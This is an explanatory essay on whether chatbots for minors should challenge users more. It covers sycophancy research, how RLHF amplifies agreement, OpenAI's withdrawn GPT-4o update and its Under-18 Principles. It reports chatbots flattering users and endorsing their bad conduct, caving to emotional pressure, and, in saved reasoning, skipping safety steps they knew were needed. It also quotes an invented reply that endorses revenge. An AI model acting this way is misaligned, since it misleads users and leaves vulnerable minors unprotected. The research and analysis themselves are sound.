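# Should AI Challenge Young Users More? Disagreement and Friction in Chatbots for Minors

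## What friction means and why chatbots tend to agree

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and then adjust so that people like the replies. This adjustment also tends to make the chatbots agree with the user. When the user is a minor (anyone under 18), companies often add gentler wording, more reassurance and tighter limits on topics. Some psychologists and AI researchers object that children (here, under 13) and adolescents (13 to 17) learn to reason and to live with other people partly through disagreement. They argue that chatbots for minors should therefore challenge their users more. Others want protection to come first, or would rather leave the disagreeing to people.

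*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had tried a chatbot. The share was 58% at ages 9 to 12, 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. Among those who use any kind of AI, including the summaries that search engines show, 89% have used it for fun, 85% for schoolwork, 40% to practice conversations or social skills, and 37% to discuss their feelings or personal problems.

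Personal use looks rarer in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025. Of 1,458 adolescents, 64% used chatbots, 57% had searched for information with them and 54% had got help with schoolwork, but only 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Two differences in measurement explain part of the gap between this 12% and Common Sense Media's 37%. The 37% is a share of AI users, or roughly 32% of everyone surveyed, and "discussing feelings or personal problems" is a looser description than "emotional support". Depending on the question, roughly an eighth to a third of adolescents have taken something personal to an AI. When Common Sense Media asked its respondents where they would go first with their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot.

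### Four kinds of friction

Friction is anything in an exchange that makes the user stop, reconsider, justify, wait or work instead of getting immediate agreement or an immediate answer. A chatbot can create friction over facts by correcting a user who thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra. It can create friction over moral or social judgments by doubting that a user was right to drop a classmate from a group chat. It can also create friction over effort by giving hints when the user wanted the finished answer, and over use through measures such as break reminders and time limits.

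Companies already offer the last two as features. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a review of the settings that OpenAI launched for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026, describes a Study mode that gives hints, follow-up questions and knowledge checks instead of answers. It also describes reminders to take a break, and Quiet Hours that a parent can set.

The debate over challenging minors is mainly about moral and social judgments, and secondarily about facts, because those are the only areas where the chatbot disagrees with the user. A chatbot that gives a hint instead of a full answer holds back some of the work without disagreeing. But hints rest on a similar idea about learning, and schoolwork is too large a part of what minors do with chatbots to leave out. Break reminders don't contradict the user either, and they matter least here.

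Facts and social judgments should also be treated separately because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points to two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite order. Gemini was the most prone to agree on SycEval, which mostly tests whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims, and the least prone on ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model flatters the user's conduct and self-image.

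### Sycophancy, factual and social

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or affirm users when the facts or the situation do not justify it. The factual kind is fairly easy to measure. Researchers ask a model a question, push back when it answers correctly, and count how often it abandons that answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this "regressive sycophancy", as opposed to the harmless case in which pressure moves a model from a wrong answer to a right one.

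Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image. Factual tests miss it because a reply can contradict what the user wrote and still flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies, "You did what's right for you."

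To see how common this is, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. In every post, voters had blamed the writer. Eleven AI models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases on average. Across all the advice questions in the study, the models affirmed users 49% more often than human respondents did. Reddit voters are an unusual group to compare against, and in the preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that their human baseline probably reflects prevailing American norms. Still, a difference in norms doesn't fully explain why the models sided with about half of the writers whom nearly everyone else blamed.

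Those eleven models are now old, but newer ones also tend to agree with users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations in favor of what the user was inclined to do than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. The study measures only the balance of reasons, so it cannot show how much of the support was unwarranted.

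### How training on human ratings rewards agreement

A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the scoring is based on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict their picks, and the chatbot is then trained to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

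If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, this procedure can amplify that preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and a simple example with made-up numbers shows the idea. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard model of such comparisons, the gap between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of those odds. Suppose also that the chatbot agrees half the time before this stage, and that all agreeing replies score alike, as do all correcting ones. Optimization then multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β, where β is how strongly training favors high scores. With β at 1, the chatbot agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β at 3 it agrees 77% of the time, and with β at 5, 88%.

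Their general result is that sycophancy rises when, among the replies the model might already give, those that agree with the user tend to score higher, with extra weight on the very highest scores. Training of this kind therefore amplifies an existing tendency rather than creating one. When the model is already sure of its answer regardless of what the user thinks, there is almost nothing to amplify.

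Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger pool made the output more sycophantic, while on the rest it made the output less so. Human ratings therefore favor correction more often than not when a question has a factual answer. Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a correct answer, so raters' liking for agreement probably has more influence there, though this experiment did not test that.

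Explanations for why raters would lean that way are partly guesswork. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing reply feels more supportive and spares the user embarrassment, or that the rater shares the user's misconception. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, blame the instructions, because companies ask raters which reply is more "helpful", "polite" or "empathetic" and give them no reason to consider how the other people involved would react to the advice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* disputes that preference data are the main cause of chatbots' tendency to agree.

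In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not catch the problem in its trials, where the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

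### Warmth is not agreement

Kindness does not require agreement, though people who defend agreeable chatbots for minors often have kindness in mind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Warmth in this sense depends mostly on tone, while agreement depends on whether the reply endorses what the user believes or did. A teacher can kindly tell a pupil that an answer is wrong, and Compton and Nagendran want chatbots to do the same. They call this contingent feedback, meaning feedback that changes with what the person did, so that a good apology and a bad one get different responses while the chatbot stays warm toward the person.

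In today's models, changing the tone tends to change the content too. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the replies in a set of conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same information, then retrained five models on the result. The warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. They also made more factual errors, and the difference was largest when the user's message expressed sadness (11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.4 on plain questions). Retraining in a cold style did not cause comparable problems, so the warmth itself seems to be responsible. The experiment used test prompts rather than real users of any age. But a company that softens its chatbot's replies to unhappy adolescents may well make the chatbot agree with them more, without intending to.

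Trying to make chatbots less sycophantic can also make them too cold. In tests reported in *FIGS* (2026), eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it made seven of them significantly worse at giving users the validation their situation called for. On a smaller set of conversations, even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of four models. Warm disagreement is therefore possible, but telling a model to be more accurate is not enough to produce it.

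Changing a chatbot's tone does not make up for sycophantic content. Cheng and colleagues gave adults sycophantic advice in either a friendly or a machine-like style, and the style made no significant difference to how much the advice swayed the participants' judgment of a conflict.

### One message, four replies

A 14-year-old writes to a chatbot late in the evening. She told a friend a secret, the friend passed it on, and now half the class knows. She is about to post a secret the friend once told her. The girl and the four replies below are invented.

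| Reply | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | "That's a real betrayal, and you have every right to be furious. She broke the trust first. If you post hers, at least she'll find out how it feels." |
| Neutral | "Some people in your place would post it so that she knows how it feels. Others would talk to her first, or leave it for a few days. There are upsides and downsides to each, and it's your call." |
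| Challenging | "That was a rotten thing to do to you, and of course you're angry. I don't think posting her secret is fair, though. You know what tonight feels like, and you'd be doing it to her. What do you want to be different on Monday, and would posting get you there?" |
| Protective | "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. Please don't post anything right now. This is something to take to a parent, a school counselor or another adult you trust, tonight if you can." |

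The agreeing reply contains no false statement, so it would pass a test of factual sycophancy even though it endorses something it shouldn't. The friend may be typing her own version of events into the same chatbot, and comparing the two replies would expose the problem. ELEPHANT includes 1,591 pairs of posts for this kind of comparison, each pair describing one conflict from both sides. If a model clears both parties of wrongdoing, its verdict depends on who is asking.

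Cheng and colleagues noted in their preprint that suggestions can work as implicit approval when they leave the user's framing untouched. The neutral reply seems cautious, but it presents the post as a normal option by listing it among the things that "some people" would do. The challenging reply starts as warmly as the agreeing one, then argues against the plan with a reason and a question she has to answer for herself. The protective reply is also meant to stop her, but it gives no argument and leaves the reasoning to an adult who may be asleep.

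There are three positions on what the chatbot should do for her. People who want chatbots to challenge users more, including Compton and Nagendran, want it to tell her how others are likely to react to the post and why, because she learns little from approval she would get whatever she did. Others put protection first, as OpenAI's Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17 do. They care most that nobody is harmed tonight and that an adult gets involved, even if she learns less about arguing. A third group wants a friend, parent or teacher to disagree with her instead of the chatbot. This view is consistent with the judgment in Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* that AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18.

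## The case for more challenge

People who want chatbots to challenge minors more usually start from how social skills develop. Their argument has three premises:

1. Young people learn how to treat others from responses that vary with what they do.
2. Agreeable chatbots respond in much the same way whatever the user did.
3. Adolescence is when people refine the skills that depend on such responses, including handling conflict and repairing a friendship.

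Proponents of more challenge conclude that a chatbot for minors should disagree when the user's conduct or reasoning warrants it. Compton and Nagendran give the fullest version of the argument. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) makes a milder recommendation that developers train companion chatbots to disagree gently when appropriate. It suggests that avoiding personas that are never critical might preserve users' tolerance for the friction in healthy relationships.

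### Why approval that never varies carries no information

Compton and Nagendran build on B. F. Skinner's account of operant conditioning, in which a situation prompts someone to act and the consequence makes them more or less likely to act that way again. For example, a teenager makes a joke and the others laugh or go quiet, or someone apologizes and the friend softens or gets angrier. The same behavior can work in one setting and fail in another, so people need many such reactions to learn what works where.

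Young users can learn from reactions only if good and bad attempts get different ones. As an invented example, suppose half of a boy's apologies are good. His friend accepts 80% of the good apologies and 20% of the bad ones, so when the friend accepts, the boy can be 80% sure that he apologized well. Praise from a chatbot that praises 95% of his apologies, good or bad, would leave him only 50% sure, the same as before.

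Even preschoolers seem to give less weight to praise from someone who praises everything. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed forty children aged 4 and 5 two videos of teachers judging a pupil's tracings, half of them good and half bad. One teacher called every tracing great. The other praised only the good ones and said of the rest, "Hm, this one's okay!" Each child had also made two tracings, which the experimenter hid in envelopes, saying that each teacher had praised one of them. When asked which was their best, 72.5% of the children picked the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. A follow-up with 23 four-year-olds ruled out the possibility that children simply prefer teachers who praise less often. Both teachers in it praised equally often, but one praised the good tracings and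 the other praised the bad ones, and 74% of the children trusted the one who praised the good tracings.

That result supports the first premise better than it supports the conclusion. The selective teacher kept a positive tone and never criticized anything. She only withheld praise, and the children learned from that. They could also see which of the pupil's tracings were bad, whereas an adolescent asking about a quarrel often can't judge her own conduct. Children also don't always discount empty praise. In *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise*, children who heard stories about a failed puzzle rated their performance higher when the teacher praised it than when the teacher gave no feedback, but they reported less motivation.

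Real chatbots do not approve of everything. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested withheld affirmation about half the time when Reddit voters had blamed the writer of a post. How much their approval tells a user also depends on how often they affirm writers who did nothing wrong. If that share were 90%, approval would raise the probability that a writer was in the right from 50% to about 64%. On those numbers, approval is weak evidence that the writer was right, and it would be no evidence at all if chatbots approved of everyone.

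### Why adolescence might matter more

Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, gives a developmental reason to worry about adolescents in particular. Their peers' reactions come to matter more to them while their judgment and emotional control are still maturing. Disagreement, embarrassment and rejection create a mismatch between what an adolescent expected and what happened, which prompts her to revise her assumptions and try something else. How strongly people weigh such feedback also changes during these years. A chatbot that reassures her whatever she does produces few of these mismatches.

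Neugnot-Cerioli combines earlier research with consultations, a two-day workshop and a policy discussion at the Paris Peace Forum. In one workshop exercise, which Neugnot-Cerioli presents as a thought experiment, participants wrote two chatbot replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous when the teenager talks to other friends. Both replies recommended a calm conversation, but in one the chatbot also claimed to have been through the same thing and asked the teenager to report back. Participants judged that reply riskier. No adolescents took part, and neither reply disagreed with the teenager, so the exercise is not evidence on whether challenge helps. Neugnot-Cerioli does not claim to have proved any long-term effect.

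The workshop did agree that chatbots for under-18s should not default to "systematic hyper-agreeableness". This limits agreement, and a chatbot could meet this standard without challenging users more than it does now.

The strength of the developmental argument also depends on how much of an adolescent's feedback comes from a chatbot. Most minors in Common Sense Media's survey would still go first to people with their feelings, and people can react as they see fit. The argument is strongest for the minority who ask a chatbot for advice they would otherwise get from a friend or parent.

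### Contingent AI

Compton and Nagendran want a chatbot that would praise a good apology by naming what worked: "That repair is effective because it names the impact without overexplaining." It would warn a user who wrote a pushy message that the other person may comply but feel pressured. If a user writes, "You didn't do a good job on that," an agreeable chatbot would apologize, while a contingent one would offer to improve but ask what didn't work, as a colleague might. The user then learns that vague criticism is hard to act on.

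Today's training contains no direct signal about how social advice turned out. Compton and Nagendran would add a second model, the "social consequence model", to estimate this. For the 14-year-old who wants to post her friend's secret, a language model would first draft several replies. The second model would then predict each draft's effects, such as how empathetic it would seem, whether it would provoke defensiveness or openness, and whether it would make a repair more likely. The system would send the draft with the best combination of fluent wording and expected effects, given what the girl seems to want. To train the second model, developers would need transcripts of two people talking, with data on how each affected the other, or simulated conversations in which the characters react to what they hear.

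The proposal would also have evaluators judge the whole conversation instead of rating replies one at a time. Compton and Nagendran describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov process. It moves from one state to the next, and evaluators have to infer the states, which include trust, resistance, clarity and emotional closeness, from the incomplete evidence of the text. Suppose the girl bristles at an objection but five messages later drafts a calm note to her friend. Evaluators who rated only the objection might mark it down for irritating her, while those who rated the whole conversation could give it credit for the note. Evaluators could also estimate whether a different reply at that point would have led to a better outcome.

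It is unclear whose reaction the second model should predict. The argument about learning concerns the friend, whom the system knows only from the girl's account. Yet Compton and Nagendran have the model score the chatbot's replies, partly on how defensive the replies would make someone. If that person is the girl, the system might learn tact or might learn to agree with her again. They concede that all these variables are imperfect proxies, which researchers would have to validate in different populations.

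They also warn that a contingent chatbot could criticize too much, or mistake a culturally different way of speaking for a bad one. Users might learn to please a stricter model rather than get on with people, and their friendships would be no better. Their research agenda therefore includes checking that the chatbot doesn't overreact to minor missteps, and testing whether users apply what they learn with other people. For children and adolescents, they add that AI should support practice with people and never substitute for it.

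All of this is a proposal, with no working system or data behind it. Nagendran also has a commercial interest in the subject. The ASU+GSV Summit's speaker profile, *Arjun Nagendran*, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Relativ.ai, which uses AI for personalized learning and career training.

### Desirable difficulties

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2026) reaches a similar recommendation from research on learning. The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning harder but help people remember and apply what they learned. Jiao and colleagues extend the idea to emotions. They argue that people learn to calm their own anxiety, question a gloomy interpretation and tolerate conflict through repeated exposure to manageable stress, and that a chatbot that soothes an adolescent every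 time takes away this practice.

Jiao and colleagues blame adult raters for part of the problem. If an adolescent concludes from one bad lunch break that nobody will ever like him, a chatbot could comfort him or ask what evidence he has. Jiao and colleagues say that adults prefer the comforting reply because they judge it in isolation and never find out whether he copes better six months later. This is plausible, but they report no ratings that would confirm it.

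Their remedy, "Stoic Architectures", starts with a penalty during training:

reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

Similarity measures how closely the emotional tone of the reply matches that of the user's message. A reply is penalized only if its similarity exceeds the threshold τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the suggested values of 0.3 for τ and 0.1 for λ, a reply with a similarity of 0.8 has its reward reduced by 0.05. A separate AI model would also compare pairs of replies against written principles, favoring replies that distinguish feelings from facts and encourage users to solve problems themselves. During conversations, a classifier would estimate how agitated the user is. The chatbot would keep its usual warmth unless the estimate rose above a set level, at which point it would drop emotional adjectives, base its statements on evidence and stop offering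 unconditional validation.

The penalty is a poor tool against social sycophancy because it applies to replies that match the user's mood, whether or not they endorse her plan. A calm reply telling the 14-year-old to go ahead and post could avoid it, while "of course you're angry, but don't" could trigger it. The written principles address content and might catch the calm endorsement. The classifier is harder to defend because it makes the chatbot cooler when the user is most upset, even if she has done nothing wrong.

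Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might miss acute distress, and they call for safety overrides in a crisis. They expect some users would leave for more flattering competitors. They also worry that a preference for detached objectivity would impose Western norms on cultures that value social harmony more.

The only data they present come from Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, in which heavier AI users had lower critical-thinking scores (a correlation of −0.68). This may be because weaker critical thinkers use AI more. Critical thinking is also a different skill from calming oneself down or making up with a friend, so extending the argument from learning to emotions still rests on analogy.

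### From less sycophancy to more challenge

Even if constant agreement harms young people, added challenge might not help them, because the harm could disappear once the chatbot stops approving of everything. Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a challenging one can't settle this, since the two differ in both how much they affirm and how much they object. For this reason, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot as their main comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, though they studied only adults.

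Contingent feedback doesn't have to mean more disagreement overall, either. Suppose a boy shows a chatbot ten messages before sending them, and eight are fine. A contingent chatbot would support those eight, sometimes more warmly than a current one would, and object to the other two. Criticizing all ten would be as uninformative as praising all ten. A company that simply told its chatbot to push back on minors more often would not be following Compton and Nagendran's advice.

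Advocates can reply that a chatbot often can't give a neutral answer. If the girl asks whether it is fair to post the secret, a chatbot that stops agreeing has to say no or avoid the question, and she may read a list of pros and cons as permission. In cases like hers, reducing sycophancy is nearly the same as increasing disagreement. This argument supports disagreeing with users who ask for a verdict on a bad plan, but it does not justify looking for something to dispute when the plan is reasonable.

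Another difficulty is that a chatbot can only predict a social consequence. In Skinner's account the learner acts and something happens, whereas the girl only reads a prediction that her friend will be hurt. Advocates can answer that the prediction gives her a chance to reconsider before she shares the secret, much as a parent's warning would. Experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) likewise saw companions as a possible place to practice reflection and emotional control, if the prompts are well designed. They also pointed out that chat lacks the tone, facial expressions and timing that help adolescents notice when someone is uncomfortable.

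*Filter Babel* (2026) adds that designers could adjust the amount of friction, which isn't possible in ordinary conflict. They could offer mild friction to a young person whom a real argument would overwhelm, then withdraw it as she becomes more resilient. However, the paper expresses doubt that designed discomfort can reproduce an encounter with someone who has a will of their own and can act on it.

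Advocates can also point out that making chatbots agreeable by default is itself a design choice, and Neugnot-Cerioli argues that waiting for long-term studies would leave a gap while adoption grows quickly. That is a good reason to stop chatbots from endorsing bad plans now, but a weaker one for adding challenge as a routine feature. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that most countermeasures were still only proposals, with few built and even fewer evaluated. Many of the evaluations measured technical performance rather than protection from harm. Contingent AI is also still a proposal. To show that its challenges add a benefit, a trial would have to compare it with a chatbot that merely avoids sycophancy and find that the minors who used Contingent AI handled their next real quarrel better.

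## The case for protection first

Someone can accept that constant approval teaches a young user little and still think safety should come before teaching. On this view, a company should give up some of the learning that disagreement might bring whenever doing so lowers a minor's risk of serious harm.

### Harms that nobody can undo

An adolescent who follows bad advice about a quarrel can usually patch things up the next week, and a friend or parent may raise the objection that the chatbot left out, but a suicide is irreversible. Suppose a company is choosing a default tone for a million adolescents who write about a bad day. A more challenging tone would help 50,000 of them see their situation a little more clearly but would contribute to one suicide. Few people would accept that trade. Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether challenge adds to the risk of suicide at all, but defenders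 of protection can answer that this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, a December 2025 news story, describes several wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT coached teenagers to take their own lives or failed to respond properly to their suicidal feelings. OpenAI has denied the allegations in one of these cases, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Claimants also argue that the company lacked adequate guardrails and influenced vulnerable users to make harmful decisions, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

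If the allegations are true, they are a strong reason for better safeguards. But they aren't evidence against chatbots disagreeing with young users, because the plaintiffs describe a chatbot that went along with a user or missed the danger.

### Distress that the chatbot misses

A school counselor can see that a pupil looks exhausted, but a chatbot usually has only the typed words, which may not mention the real problem. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbot replies, includes a test message from a user who has just got a bad grade and asks about tall bridges. A reader has to connect the two to see the danger.

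*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots make such connections. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about adolescents aged 13 to 17. One language model played the adolescent, and another scored the replies of 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria. Each scenario ran with and without an instruction, based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put the user's safety first. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But when the signs of suicide risk were indirect, the chatbots failed to respond to them in 52% of cases, with or without the instruction.

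Some of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before they reply. At the start of a conversation, this reasoning almost always included the details that clinicians had flagged, but in 30% of cases it did not identify them as a risk. Telling a chatbot to be careful does little good if it doesn't recognize the risk.

Suppose 1,000 adolescents tell a chatbot about a quarrel, and 20 of them are suicidal but only hint at it. If the 52% held for real users, the chatbot would treat about ten of the 20 as having an ordinary quarrel. The company can't identify those ten and reserve its gentlest replies for them, so the protective answer is to be gentle with all 1,000.

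I find the first half of that reasoning stronger than the second.

The ten users the chatbot missed needed it to ask what was going on, and a softer tone would not have met that need. The clinicians' criteria therefore cover whether a chatbot notices the hints and asks the right follow-up questions.

### Criticism from a machine

When a friend calls a girl selfish, she can weigh the remark against what she knows about the friend, who may have been tired or jealous, or may say the same about everyone. She has much less to go on when the criticism comes from a chatbot, which sounds equally fluent whether it is right or wrong and has heard only her side. Young children may be even worse at judging when to ignore it. The preschoolers who saw through a teacher's indiscriminate praise could compare it with the tracings, but a child has nothing similar to check a chatbot's criticism against after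 a quarrel.

This worry is more plausible for an 8-year-old than for a 17-year-old. It is also a reason to avoid flattering children, because a child who can't tell when to ignore a chatbot's criticism probably can't tell when to ignore its praise either.

### The developer's duty of care

A company that offers a product to children has a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms, even if a careful parent might have prevented them. The company sets the defaults and can change them for everyone at once, while a 13-year-old cannot inspect the system or negotiate its terms. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility for safe access should not fall primarily on parents or young people, and that companies should build in appropriate safeguards by default.

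The duty to protect young users also covers the foreseeable harms of chatbots agreeing with them. Developers can't claim to be surprised by these harms after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

The American Psychological Association (APA) also encourages developers to take developmentally appropriate precautions and to be more protective with younger users. It reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) includes a statement from the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans. The APA thinks AI tools might benefit children and adolescents if they are balanced with human interaction. It also wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use and discuss it with them, so that young people think critically about what chatbots offer and develop "independent thinking and skills". Advocates of challenge have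 a similar aim, though the APA gives the job to adults.

### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on December 18, 2025. They apply to users aged 13 to 17 and rest on four commitments:

- put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- promote real-world support from family, friends and professionals
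- treat teens like teens
- be transparent

The full text of OpenAI's first commitment is narrower than the slogan suggests. The model must choose the safer option when a user's other interests, such as intellectual freedom, conflict with "serious safety concerns". A teenager's annoyance at hearing that her plan is unfair is not a serious safety concern. Treating teens like teens means speaking with warmth and respect, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.

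More specific rules cover self-harm, romantic and violent roleplay, graphic detail, dangerous activities, disordered eating and secrets about harm. On honesty, the December principles require the model to explain what it can and cannot do and to remind teenagers that it is not human. They contain no rule about disagreeing with a teenager or flattering one. But they do require the model to take extra care not to enable "any appearance critiques", so it should not give a boy an honest rating of his face if he asks for one.

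OpenAI's announcement made clear that its general rules also apply to teenagers. Those rules have addressed flattery since at least February 2025, when The Verge reported that OpenAI wanted its models to give honest feedback instead of empty praise and to correct users' false statements. But the rule against sycophancy has had less authority than the rules for minors. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a "user-level" rule in the February 2025 version, which means that a user can explicitly override it. The Under-18 Principles are "root" rules, which nobody in the conversation can override. Under that arrangement, a 15-year-old could ask for only encouragement and get it, as long as it broke no safety rule.

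OpenAI updated the principles when it launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. The company automatically gives users this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the product should help teenagers learn, think critically and use AI with confidence. The earlier principles banned romantic roleplay, and the updated ones also ban romantic language in general, any hint that the chatbot has feelings or is conscious, and anything that encourages a teenager to depend on it emotionally. These additions mainly limit closeness between teenagers and the chatbot, but the rule on dependence could also restrain flattery if flattery is what keeps a lonely teenager coming back.

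ChatGPT for Teens already adds friction when a student seems to be dodging an assignment, with a reminder that can redirect her to Study Mode. OpenAI is evidently willing to withhold what a teenager asks for when it thinks she will learn more that way. This doesn't show that the safeguards work, and the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s in October 2026.

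On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its whole Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). They ask the model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the order of authority fundamentally the same and the red-line principles unchanged. These principles are OpenAI's highest-level commitments, such as never letting its models facilitate child abuse. The new version also keeps a rule against flattery. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

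A new OpenAI passage that Mowshowitz quotes fits the case of the 14-year-old with her friend's secret quite well. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as their decision. With the girl, the model would ask what she wants to be different on Monday and leave the choice to her. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

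### Other developers

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT* (Dicki, 2026) notes that Meta expanded its own safety tools for teenagers in October 2025. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. Parents and testers can check whether a model follows a definite rule. A model that relies on character has to judge when a 14-year-old needs to be challenged, which allows more tact but is harder to verify.

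Giving models the same instruction doesn't make them behave alike either. With the same teen-aware instruction, failure rates in SAFE-Teen ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Protection often requires disagreement

A chatbot that protects a minor sometimes has to refuse her, contradict her or keep raising a subject she wants to drop. Mock and colleagues tested how well chatbots hold a limit under pressure by copying a conversation at the point where the chatbot set one. In one copy the simulated adolescent accepted the limit, and in another she kept asking and applied emotional pressure. Without the teen-aware instruction, the pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. With the instruction, the increase was still 9.9 points for mental health diagnosis.

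Turning down outside help had a similar effect. When the adolescent declined a suggestion such as talking to a parent, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instruction, but by only 1.6 with it. In a small share of cases, the saved reasoning showed that a chatbot had noticed a risk and then decided to skip or delay a step that the criteria required. It almost always gave the adolescent's refusal as the reason. One chatbot reasoned that the user didn't want to tell anyone, so it wouldn't push resources.

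The adolescents were simulated, and no real adolescents checked whether the conversations were lifelike. The scoring model agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgments in a sample of 30 conversations, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied at all. The comparison is still informative because the conversations were identical up to the adolescent's reply. One way the chatbots failed to protect the adolescents was by giving in to them.

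The Under-18 Principles sometimes require this kind of firmness. They bar the model from teaching a minor to hide symptoms or supplies related to unsafe behavior from trusted caregivers, however good the minor's reasons sound. The December commitments also do not rule out the challenging reply to the girl with the secret. That reply was warm, did not talk down to her, and opposed a plan that would have hurt someone. Suggesting that she talk to her mother in the morning would have added real-world support without removing the argument.

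### How softening could crowd out challenge

This is most likely to happen when the model refuses a teenager's request. Under the principles, it should then acknowledge her concern, offer safer alternatives and suggest a trusted adult or professional. Those steps are sensible when she asks for something dangerous, but they don't include explaining what is wrong with the plan. In one scenario from *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, a 14-year-old and his 16-year-old girlfriend want to have a baby, and he asks how to prepare. A simple refusal would leave his plan unchanged, but the chatbot could instead ask how they would pay for things, who would look after the baby during school, and what their parents think.

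Quick referral has a similar drawback. OpenAI's page for parents, *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, lists encouraging them to seek support from a parent or guardian among the default instructions for teenagers. A suicidal user needs that referral at once. A girl annoyed with her friend may need it too, but if the chatbot offers nothing else, she gets no feedback on whether she is being fair.

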